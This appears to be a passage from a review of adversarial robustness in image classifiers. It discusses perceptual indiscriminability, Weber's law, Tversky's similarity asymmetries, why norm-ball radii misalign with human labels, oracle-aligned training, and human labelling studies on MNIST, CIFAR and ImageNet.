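Like the prediction-change definition, these definitions compare the classifier's two outputs with each other and ignore the true label. A regular classifier can therefore mislabel every input. It must use all m labels, which rules out constant classifiers.

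### Why chains of lookalikes rule out regular classifiers

Suppose that a chain of inputs, each indiscriminable from the next, joins any two inputs. Then every classifier that uses at least two labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. To prove this, pick two inputs with different labels and a chain between them:

x₀ ≈ x₁ ≈ x₂ ≈ … ≈ xₙ

Consider the first input in the chain from x₀ whose label differs from that of x₀. The input just before it has the same label as x₀. These two neighbours are indiscriminable but have different labels, so they are adversarial Doppelgängers.

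More generally, chains divide the inputs into what Kamberov calls elementary sets, with no chain running from one set to another. A regular classifier must give every input in an elementary set the same label. A problem with m labels is therefore well defined exactly when there are at least m elementary sets. With two labels and four elementary sets, for instance, the sets can be divided into two groups in seven ways.

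Weber's law provides an example in which a chain of indiscriminable pairs connects any two inputs. Under this law, the smallest difference a person can detect is a fixed fraction of the stimulus. Let the fraction be 0.02, in line with the threshold of about 2% that the philosopher Ned Block gives for some visual stimuli, and let the inputs be all intensities from 1 to 10. Two intensities are indiscriminable if the larger is less than 1.02 times the smaller. This relation isn't transitive, because a person can't tell 1 from 1.015 or 1.015 from 1.03, but can tell 1 from 1.03.

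Intensity can rise from 1 to 10 in 117 steps, each multiplying it by about 1.0199, without a person noticing a difference at any single step. Any classifier that calls 1 "low" and 10 "high" must change its answer at one of these steps, however it was trained.

The same argument applies to photographs. Turning any CIFAR-10 photograph into any other takes at most 783,360 (3,072 × 255) changes, each shifting a single value by one colour step. If nobody can see such a change, as seems likely, then a chain of images, each indiscriminable from the next, leads from every cat to every truck. In that case, every classifier that covers all storable images and uses two labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. The oracle has them too, so it violates the consistency condition of Mahloujifar and colleagues.

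We can still construct an equivalence relation from Weber's law, but their theorem becomes useless. If we count two intensities as the same whenever a chain of indistinguishable intensities joins them, the whole interval is a single class, and consistency allows only one label. If we instead count them as the same only when they have the same phenomenal neighbourhood, each class contains a single number, so resampling returns the input unchanged and gives no protection.

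### Topology and the graph distance

Kamberov defines a perceptual topology as the smallest topology in which every phenomenal neighbourhood is open. For intensities from 1 to 10, no pseudometric can produce this topology. Every open set that contains 1 contains everything between 1 and 1.02, including 1.01. In a pseudometric topology, 1 and 1.01 would therefore be at distance zero, and every open set that contains 1.01 would have to contain 1. But the open neighbourhood of 1.025 runs from about 1.005 to 1.046, so it contains 1.01 but not 1.

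This failure comes only from the ends of the interval. In the middle, neighbourhoods overlap in open sets as small as we like. For example, the neighbourhoods of 2.95 and 3.05 share only the numbers between about 2.990 and 3.009. The supplement to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* also applies Weber's law to all positive numbers, which have no end points. The perceptual topology is then the ordinary one given by the distance |x − y|, although Kamberov reports knowing of no perceptual topologies that are metric.

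The topology also discards the scale of perception, as in the theorems of Wang and colleagues. On the positive numbers, a person who notices differences as small as 2% has the same perceptual topology as one who notices only differences of 50% or more.

Kamberov's graph distance preserves how far apart inputs are. It treats inputs as points in a network and links every indiscriminable pair. If the shortest chain from x to y has n links, their perceptual distance is n/(1 + n). If no chain exists, the distance is 1. Doppelgängers are one link apart, so their distance is 1/2. Inputs two links apart are at distance 2/3, and the intensities 1 and 10 are at 117/118.

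This distance is a metric, but it produces a different topology from the perceptual one. No two distinct inputs are closer than 1/2, so every set is open, and topological comparisons with a classifier's distance are again uninformative. Strong-robustness avoids this problem because it uses a cut-off. If D₂ is the graph distance and δ₂ is 0.6, then D₂ < δ₂ holds exactly when the inputs are indiscriminable. The same construction works for any reflexive, symmetric relation. A metric can therefore serve as the reference even when the relation isn't transitive, as long as closeness means falling below a cut-off.

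### Is the failure of transitivity real?

Philosophers have debated this question since at least 1951, mostly for colour. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, describe someone choosing beige paint. Chips 1 and 2 look the same, and so do chips 2 and 3, but chips 1 and 3 look different. Most philosophers conclude from such experiences that looking the same isn't transitive.

Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues that looking the same is transitive, because the alternative would force us to give up the truisms that two things that look the same have the same appearance and that if one of them looks red, both do. The second truism leads to a paradox for a series of thirty patches that runs from red to yellow. If each patch looks the same as the next and the first looks red, then the last should look red too, but it looks yellow. Fara's solution is that two neighbouring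 patches somewhere in the series do look different.

Chuard and Corry reply that the second truism is compatible with non-transitivity. Patches 5 and 7 can look different from each other while patches 5, 6 and 7 all look red. A series of thirty with one noticeable break could also still contain many non-transitive triples elsewhere.

A single non-transitive triple contradicts the assumption of Mahloujifar and colleagues, whereas Kamberov's impossibility result needs an unbroken chain between inputs with different labels. A break of the kind Fara proposes could therefore make a regular classifier possible. *Perceptual indiscriminability* (De Clercq and Horsten, 2004) defends an older proof of non-transitivity on the grounds that our powers of discrimination are finite and changes too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

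Other critics say that chip 2 may look slightly different beside chip 1 than beside chip 3, in which case the two comparisons concern different appearances. *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites* argues that a modified form of non-transitivity survives even after allowing for this dependence on context. Morrison (2013), in *Anti-Atomism about Color Representation*, objects that if such a tiny change in one chip always altered how its neighbour looks, the flicker of a lamp should constantly alter how everything looks.

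Morrison holds that people perceive relations, such as "exactly the same colour as", more fundamentally than they perceive the shade of each object. This would undermine the oracle's feature map g₂, which describes each input separately. If g₂ gave every chip a shade, and looking the same meant having the same shade, looking the same would be transitive.

Much of this debate has limited relevance to robustness, because Kamberov's definitions need only judgments about what a person can tell apart. Morrison's puzzle begins with such judgments about chips, and the responses he discusses accept them and dispute only what follows about how the chips look.

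The answer also depends on what "indistinguishable" means. Hellie (2005), in *Noise and perceptual indiscriminability*, attributes apparent failures of transitivity to perceptual noise and says that whether they are genuine depends on how we define transitivity. Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, finds Hellie's argument inconclusive but defends non-transitivity, with some qualifications, on other grounds. Morrison (2015), in *Triangulating How Things Look*, describes Weber's law as one consequence of visual noise.

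A simple model from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of noisy perception, shows how the definition of "looks the same" matters. Suppose an intensity x produces an internal signal of ln x plus random noise, and an observer must say which of two intensities is greater. If the observer is right 75% of the time when the intensities differ by 2%, the model predicts 63% for a 1% difference and 91% for a 4% difference.

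If "indiscriminable" means that the observer is right less than 75% of the time, we get the relation from the Weber example, which isn't transitive. If it means that the observer does no better than guessing over any number of trials, only identical intensities are indiscriminable, and the relation is transitive. Under both definitions, the observer's performance depends only on the metric |ln x − ln y|, and applying a cut-off to a metric is enough to produce non-transitive judgments.

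Kamberov also contrasts people with neural networks, for which indiscriminability is transitive, but the comparison uses different standards for the two. The paper counts two inputs as indiscriminable to a network if they produce identical activations in one of its layers, and exact equality is always transitive. If the activations could differ by a small tolerance, the network's relation would usually not be transitive either.

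### Do similarity judgments obey the rules of a metric?

Even if yes-or-no judgments come from an underlying graded distance, that distance might not be a metric, because it might not be symmetric. The classic evidence is in Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, and the second group saw each pair in the opposite order. On average, the students judged the less prominent country to be more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. For instance, they judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

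This asymmetry also appears when people judge whether two things are the same. In another experiment, 32 people briefly saw pairs of block letters and compared one letter with a fixed standard. They answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky found a similar pattern in an earlier study of Morse code. Of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people answered "same" more often with the shorter signal first in 336 and with the longer one first in 181.

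Tversky explains these results with a model based on features. If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term raises the similarity for shared features, and the other two lower it for features that belong only to a or only to b. Suppose the features are strokes that each count for 1. The letter F has three strokes, and E has the same three plus one more, so S(F, E) = 3θ − β and S(E, F) = 3θ − α. If people pay more attention to the first item in a comparison, α is larger than β, and F is more similar to E than E is to F.

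Tversky also questions the rule that everything is at distance zero from itself, because people recognise some identical pairs as "same" more reliably than others. The evidence against the triangle inequality is weaker. Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba was similar to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are very different. Tversky says such examples do not necessarily refute the inequality, because whether it fails depends on how we turn judgments into distances. Distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate it, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it and keep the same order.

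Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, call the Jamaica example anecdotal and test the rule directly. They use a common psychological law under which similarity equals e raised to the power of minus distance. The triangle inequality then becomes

Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C)

If a razor and a knife have a similarity of 0.8, and so do a knife and a fork, then the rule requires a razor and a fork to have a similarity of at least 0.64. In the experiment, 59.4% of participants violated the rule for these three objects, and 41.4% did so for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Random ratings would violate it 25% of the time. Violations were significantly more common than that for 4 of the 19 sets of countries and 10 of the 21 other sets.

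Yearsley and colleagues chose sets that seemed likely to violate the rule, so these numbers do not measure how often violations happen in general. When they excluded ratings that made a violation impossible, the number of significant sets fell to 3 for countries, no longer clearly above chance, but rose to 14 for the others. Independent checks of Tversky's findings are harder to find. The *Features of similarity* page in FORRT's replication database lists only one replication of the 1977 paper, and that replication tested a claim about context instead of the metric rules.

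Most of this evidence concerns things that anyone can tell apart, such as countries, while adversarial robustness mainly concerns inputs that look nearly identical. The letter and Morse code experiments come closest to this case, because participants confused one stimulus with another. If the same asymmetry appears when people compare a photograph with an altered copy, even Kamberov's symmetric relation is a simplification.

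Wang and colleagues' D₂ could not represent asymmetric judgments, because it is symmetric whatever the oracle's features are. But the proof of the Lipschitz guarantee from the previous section uses neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality, so the guarantee would also hold for a dissimilarity measure that lacks both properties.

### What a classifier can still achieve

Kamberov's impossibility result requires an unbroken chain, so a wide enough gap between classes avoids it. In the Weber example, suppose no intensity between 3 and 3.06 occurs. A person can tell 3 from 3.06, so no chain crosses the gap, and a classifier with its boundary there is regular. But it is the only regular classifier with two labels. If the task requires a boundary at 5, the problem still counts as well defined, but every classifier that gets the labels right has adversarial Doppelgängers.

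The supplement to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* creates a gap without removing any inputs by assuming that people can distinguish any two numbers on opposite sides of a chosen point, however close. This assumption contradicts Weber's law at that point. Natural photographs of cats and trucks may have real gaps between them, but an attacker can also use the altered images that fill those gaps.

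A classifier can also create a gap by abstaining. It could output "low" up to 3, "high" from 3.06 upwards and "unsure" in between. Under Kamberov's definition, 3 and 3.01 are still adversarial Doppelgängers, because "unsure" is a third label. But the classifier never labels one of two indiscriminable intensities "low" and the other "high", and it abstains on only 0.7% of the interval.

A definition can also tolerate a small rate of failure. If all intensities from 1 to 10 are equally likely and a classifier switches from "low" to "high" at 3, only the 1.3% of inputs between 2.94 and 3.06 have adversarial Doppelgängers. If we draw indiscriminable pairs at random, the classifier gives different labels to only about 0.18% of them. This classifier fails Kamberov's strict test, but it could easily pass one that allows some exceptions, such as strong-robustness.

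A classifier that rarely gives random lookalike pairs different labels can still be easy to attack. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images is always right, except when the sum of an image's colour values is divisible by 100. It is wrong about roughly 1% of images, and it gives different labels to about 2% of random lookalike pairs with the same true label. But an attacker can make it fail on almost any image by changing at most 50 of the 3,072 colour values by one step each. Kamberov's fooling rate, the share of inputs for which an attack finds a Doppelgänger with a different label, measures this weakness and is close to 100% here.

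Higher accuracy doesn't always reduce the number of adversarial Doppelgängers either. In one example from Kamberov's supplement, inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.5, Weber's law applies on each side of zero, and the true boundary is at zero. With a Weber constant of 0.02, moving the classifier's boundary from 1.5 to 0.71 raises its accuracy from 52% to 66%, but also raises the share of inputs with adversarial Doppelgängers from 0.35% to 0.96%. Moving the boundary to zero removes them, because under Weber's law a person can tell every other number from zero.

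Kamberov also proves that, when the true labelling is regular, a sufficiently accurate classifier makes no mistakes except adversarial Doppelgängers. For example, if every phenomenal neighbourhood holds at least 10% of the probability of its class, a classifier that is right on more than 90% of each class is accurate enough. Its errors cannot fill any neighbourhood, so each misclassified input has a lookalike that the classifier gets right. The result has little practical value for photographs, because the images that look the same as a given photograph make up a tiny share of its class.

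Finally, a classifier can report probabilities instead of a single label. In the Weber example, the probability of "high" can rise evenly from 0 at intensity 1 to 100% at intensity 10, by less than one percentage point at each of the 117 steps. Inputs that a person can't tell apart then always get nearly the same probability. But a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sound an alarm, requires a cut-off, and at least one of those steps will cross it.

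## Can any norm-ball radius match human labels?

Most researchers test robustness with one norm and one radius. That works only if every harmless change is smaller in that norm than every change that alters a true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argue that norms on images fail this condition.

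### Too sensitive and too invariant

Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of failure. Both start from an input x that the classifier labels correctly and an altered input x′ within distance ε of it.

- In a sensitivity adversarial example, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that the change leaves the true label alone.
- In an invariance adversarial example, f(x′) = f(x) but h(x′) ≠ h(x), and h(x′) is still one of the task's labels.

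The last condition excludes images that the oracle places in a "garbage class", written ⊥, because they show nothing it can label. If an attacker smears a handwritten 3 until nobody can read it, the image is not an invariance adversarial example, even if the classifier still labels it "3".

The idea comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They changed the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, and set no limit on the size of the change. (MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.) Tramèr and colleagues look only at the network's final classification, so they need a limit. Without one, an attacker could replace an 8 with any other digit that the network misclassifies as an 8.

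*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that one flaw can cause both sensitivity and invariance failures. In its example, each input has 500 coordinates and lies on either an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3. The label is the sphere the input lies on. The classifier predicts the label by measuring the input's length, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can rotate a point on the outer sphere so that more of its length falls in those ten coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but its measured length drops and the classifier predicts "inner", which is a sensitivity failure. The attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and increase its length in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still predicts "inner",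 which is an invariance failure. Anyone who searched for only one kind of failure would wrongly conclude that the classifier is safe on one of the spheres.

### The argument against a single radius

Let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest change that gives x a different label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : h(x + Δ) is neither h(x) nor ⊥ }

A distance d is aligned with the oracle if, for every x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to it than any input with a different label:

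h(x₁) = h(x) and h(x₂) ≠ h(x) imply d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

Suppose a norm is misaligned at x, so that some x₁ with the same label as x is further from x than x₂, the nearest input with a different label. If the radius is below ε*(x), the ball excludes x₁, and a classifier can be robust at x and still get x₁ wrong. If the radius is ε*(x) or more, the ball includes x₂, and a classifier that is robust at x must give x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.

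Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. A change of ℓ2 length 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that gives the same label after every change of that length must label the pineapple a goldfinch. The same will happen in any collection of photographs that contains small objects, because a short ℓ2 change can cover a small object.

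Giving each input its own radius, as Chowdhury and Urner do, avoids the forced errors but still leaves out harmless changes larger than ε*(x). *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead uses a threat function that varies by direction.

### Changing digits inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which classifiers robust at large radii existed. They wrote a program that alters a digit as little as possible while making people read it as a different one. The program searches for a close match to the digit among training images of other classes, which it may shift, shear, resize or rotate by up to 20 degrees.

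For ℓ0, the program finds the pixels that differ substantially between the two images and groups them into clusters. It then copies over only some clusters, using a generative model to select the result that looks most like a digit of the new class. For ℓ∞, it moves every pixel as far towards the other image as the limit allows. The program altered 100 test digits for each norm. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

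Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original. All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

| Attack | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
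| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The gap between 37% and 88% at radius 0.4 shows that the program is a weak attacker, so its success rates underestimate how many digits have a label-changing neighbour.

The researchers then checked how often various networks agreed with the new human labels on the successful examples. An ordinary network agreed on 80% of the ℓ0 examples and 33% of the ℓ∞ examples at radius 0.3. A network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on 56% and 0%, respectively. The ordinary network was not very reliable, but every robust network did worse.

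Vulnerability to these attacks rose steadily with the training radius, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network. This doesn't follow from the argument about ε*(x), which implies errors only when the ball contains an input with a different label, and few digits are likely to have one that close. A network trained at radius 0.2 has only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it is more vulnerable to invariance examples at that radius than the ordinary network. Training made it less responsive to changes outside its ball that alter the correct label, without protecting it from changes there that preserve the label.

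### A certificate that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time. Its labels matched human labels on only 60% of those examples according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the hand-made examples, its labels matched human labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

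These figures depend little on the network. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a classifier that always kept the original label would score 63% and 12% respectively. Any other classifier with the same certificate would have the same problem. If its output is constant throughout the ball for 87% of digits, and 88% of digits have a neighbour in the ball that people relabel, then at least 75% of digits meet both conditions. The certificate is mathematically correct, but like other corrupted-instance scores it does not account for the new labels.

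A classifier can give the same label throughout a norm ball even when the human label changes within it. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can turn a 3 into an 8 by drawing the missing strokes in grey, at a brightness of 0.4. A person sees an 8, but a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 removes the grey strokes and still labels the image a 3. If the original pixels are all exactly 0 or 1, changing each by less than 0.5 can't change this classifier's label. Jacobsen et al. (2019) use a classifier of this kind as an example.

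Rounding doesn't reduce accuracy on the MNIST test set, because the set contains no digits with faint strokes. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such datasets contain "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the data and persist through changes large enough to alter that label. In a simplified version of their model, s is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. Another variable, t, is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as s in 99% of the data.

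| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ radius 0.6 | Error-region risk, ℓ∞ radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the sign of s | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses the sign of t | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The attacker can push s across zero but not t. Robust accuracy therefore favours the classifier that ignores s, the only feature that determines the label, as would adversarial training at this radius.

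Tramèr and colleagues suggest randomising such features during training so that the classifier can't rely on them. On MNIST, they rotated and shifted the digits in addition to perturbing them adversarially. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### Is an aligned distance as hard to build as a perfect classifier?

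If norms are misaligned, we could look for an aligned distance. By Lemma 4 of the same paper, building one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof constructs each from the other.

1. Suppose d is aligned. Choose one labelled example from each class, a₁ to aₘ. An input x with true label j has the same label as aⱼ and a different label from all the other examples. By alignment, d(x, aⱼ) is smaller than d(x, aₖ) for every other k, so the label of the nearest example is always correct.
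2. Suppose instead that f is a perfect classifier. Let d(x, x′) be 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same label are then always closer than inputs with different labels, so d is aligned.

The lemma is correct and follows almost immediately from the definition, because alignment is an extremely strong requirement. For example, every image of a cat must be closer to every other image of a cat than to any image of a dog. For MNIST, an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every digit without error.

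Robustness doesn't require a metric that is aligned with the labels. For example, if the inputs are numbers labelled "positive" above zero and "negative" below, the ordinary distance |x − x′| is misaligned, since 0.1 is closer to −0.1 than to 5. It still works as a reference metric, because no change shorter than |x| alters the label of x. The trade-off argument formally applies here too, since a ball of radius 0.1 around 0.1 leaves out 5. But the ball isn't defective for leaving it out, because 5 is not a slightly altered 0.1, and labelling 5 correctly is a matter of ordinary accuracy.

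Alignment also rules out every pseudometric that varies continuously with the input, as long as two classes meet somewhere. If we choose one input from each class, both very close to the meeting point, continuity makes the distance between them nearly zero. Alignment requires every other member of the first class to be even closer to the first input. In the limit, the whole first class is at distance zero from the meeting point, and by the same reasoning so is the second. By the triangle inequality, all these inputs are at distance zero from one another, so the pseudometric can't separate the classes.

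A weaker requirement is that inputs within some small distance of each other have the same label. A distance of 0 between identical inputs and 1 between all others meets this requirement without any knowledge of the classes, but it is useless because it treats no two different images as close. A useful distance has to count harmless alterations as close and label-changing ones as far away. Defining such a distance may still be much easier than classification. Someone who can't name any species of moth can often tell whether two images are versions of the same photograph of a moth, but that ability would not let them name the species in new photographs, even with one labelled example of each.

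Lemma 4 therefore rules out an easy reference only if the reference must cover every change that preserves the label. The lemma doesn't apply to a reference that covers many such changes and leaves the rest undecided. The goldfinch example is better evidence against norms than the lemma, because the noisy photograph looks like the original but is no closer to it in norm than the pineapple is.

### Training with two kinds of alteration

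In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) accept that a large ball contains images with different true labels. They divide the ball around x into an oracle-invariant set, where the true label stays the same, and an oracle-sensitive set, where it changes. Ideally, the classifier would keep its prediction on the first set and match the oracle's label on the second.

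People can't label millions of altered images during training, so oracle-aligned training constructs each kind of image by a rule. It starts with standard adversarial training and gradually increases the radius. Once the radius passes three quarters of its final value, the method alternates between two steps.

In one step, the attack perturbs the image to raise the classifier's loss while keeping a low score on LPIPS, which uses a network's internal features to measure how different two images look. The method treats the perturbed image as oracle-invariant, meaning that a human would still give it the original label, and trains the network to produce the same output for it as for the original.

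In the other step, the attack ignores LPIPS and uses a larger radius. Attacks on a robust network often produce images that resemble another class, so the method treats the network's own prediction as a stand-in for the human label. The training target is a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x″)

Here x″ is the strongly altered image, and the network is trained to output this mixture for a less altered version of it. Suppose x shows a frog, the network gives x″ a 100% probability of being a deer, and α is 0.7. The target is then 70% frog and 30% deer, instead of the 100% frog used in standard training.

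Standard adversarial training works poorly at large radii. Raising the training radius on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 cut one method's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81.12% to 64.93%. The next table compares oracle-aligned training with AWP, a leading earlier method. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the radii are 4/255 and 12/255 instead of 8/255 and 16/255.

| Dataset | Unaltered images, AWP / oracle-aligned | Smaller radius | Larger radius |
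|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.36% / 85.32% | 56.17% / 58.04% | 30.87% / 35.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.73% / 65.73% | 29.59% / 30.35% | 14.96% / 17.15% |
| SVHN | 91.91% / 94.61% | 75.72% / 77.96% | 35.49% / 39.24% |
| Imagenette | 82.73% / 82.98% | 57.40% / 59.31% | 42.52% / 48.01% |

The gains are consistent, but all of these scores use the original labels. At the larger radius, Addepalli and colleagues used two attacks that don't use the network's gradients, because these tend to preserve the true label. They did not measure accuracy on images whose true label had changed, so the results show better robustness to label-preserving changes but provide little evidence about invariance adversarial examples. Using the network's prediction as the oracle is also somewhat circular, since a network that is too invariant would supply the wrong target.

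They also found that the safe radius, within which the label stays the same, is smaller for low-contrast photographs than for high-contrast ones. The foggy ship described earlier is an extreme case. Oracle-aligned training helped most on the high-contrast images.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used human labels, though only on MNIST. Ten people labelled 500 digits made by Tramèr and colleagues' program, and the researchers trained the network on these together with ordinary adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy on 100 sensitivity attacks at radius 0.3 and on the 100 hand-made invariance examples.

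| Training | Sensitivity attacks | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gives a better balance, but on each kind it doesn't beat training on that kind alone. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with the program's labels instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

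### Photographs

MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues assumed that changes of up to 8/255 are imperceptible and never alter the label, but later studies contradict both assumptions. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people shown images altered by 8/255 noticed the change more than 80% of the time.

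In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best classifier, which has 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench, at radius 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered test images that the classifier got wrong. They judged 727 of these, about 7% of the whole test set, to be invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Most of the others showed nothing recognisable.

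If the raters were right about all the images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. A classifier would then have to disagree with people on some images to get a perfect score. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. Three raters from the same team are a small and possibly biased panel. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have fooled the raters more often.

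On the images that misled both the raters and the network, the true label changed and the network's answer changed with it, so these images are neither sensitivity nor invariance adversarial examples. Robust error still counts them as mistakes, although error-region risk would not. Any invariance adversarial examples would be among the 7,371 images on which the network's answer didn't change, and the raters never saw those images. The study therefore shows that 8/255 exceeds ε*(x) for some photographs, but it doesn't test whether adversarial training makes CIFAR-10 classifiers too invariant.

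*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two similar cases from CIFAR-100. After changes of at most 8/255, a lecture audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked model did. This evidence is anecdotal, since it covers only two images and the audience had a short list of possible answers.

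For larger photographs, the best evidence comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), which used networks to generate changes to ImageNet photographs. People saw each changed photograph for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed. At an ℓ2 norm of 30, changes generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, but with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a new category chosen in advance, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

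This is misalignment measured in people, since changes of the same length can preserve or overturn human answers, depending on direction. But it doesn't invalidate the ImageNet leaderboard, because an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most about 6 on photographs of this size, a fifth of the length in the experiment. Smaller changes may be enough to alter human answers when the distinctions are finer. In *L-WISE* (2024), low-norm changes designed to make the correct category clearer significantly shifted people's choices for photographs of moths and images of skin.

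There is a theoretical reason to expect people to have such weak points. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that for any classifier of n-by-n images, and for all but one of its classes, changing a number of pixels proportional to n, out of n² in total, is enough to change the label of nearly every image in the class. A person who assigns one label to each image is such a classifier, so the theorem covers the oracle. But the theorem concerns all possible images, most of which look like static, and the new label could be the garbage class, which ε*(x) doesn't count.

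The garbage class also accounts for the failures in Borji's (2026) *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. Borji makes large changes that turn a picture into coloured noise but keep the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of ℓ2 length 16, the network gave the original label every time with nearly full confidence. Five volunteers gave that label 8% of the time and mostly answered "cannot tell". These are not invariance adversarial examples under the definition of Tramèr and colleagues, because the image has no new label. Norm-bounded robustness does not cover them either, because the changes are about nine times as long as the longest that fits within the 8/255 ball.

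An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as easy to attack in this way. Borji reports almost no correlation on CIFAR-10 between robust accuracy and resistance to these attacks. But nearly every network failed completely, so the results vary too little to show whether adversarial training makes the problem worse.

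## Do classifiers that pass norm-bounded tests sort images as people do?

A norm-bounded test checks a classifier only inside small balls around photographs. Nearly all possible images lie outside those balls, and robust accuracy does not limit what the classifier does with them. Several groups have compared how classifiers and people sort these images, and their results seem at first to conflict.

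### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair, they searched for images that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". In earlier work, editing pixels directly to make two robust networks disagree often produced images that people couldn't recognise, so Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates images resembling ImageNet photographs. They ended up with 1,008 images, all containing object-like shapes.

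Sixty people each judged 168 of these images by choosing between the two classifiers' labels, so each image received ten judgments. On the images made to target it, each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw the image matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The contrast is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because the experiment's design fixes their average score at 50%. The two classifiers in a pair prefer different labels, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and their scores on that pair's images add up to 100%. The four overall scores (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%) therefore average exactly 50%, whatever people answered. If two of the participants had instead disagreed on every image, they would also have matched everyone else half the time on average.

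The design does allow one classifier to do much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers from each classifier's preferences in turn, with a realistic amount of noise. The classifier used to generate the answers scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which leaves the other three with an average of about 38%. The real scores therefore show that no single classifier sorts these images as people do while the other three fail. They can't show how much the four differ from people on images in general, because four classifiers that each made only rare, different mistakes could also score 50% on images selected for those mistakes.

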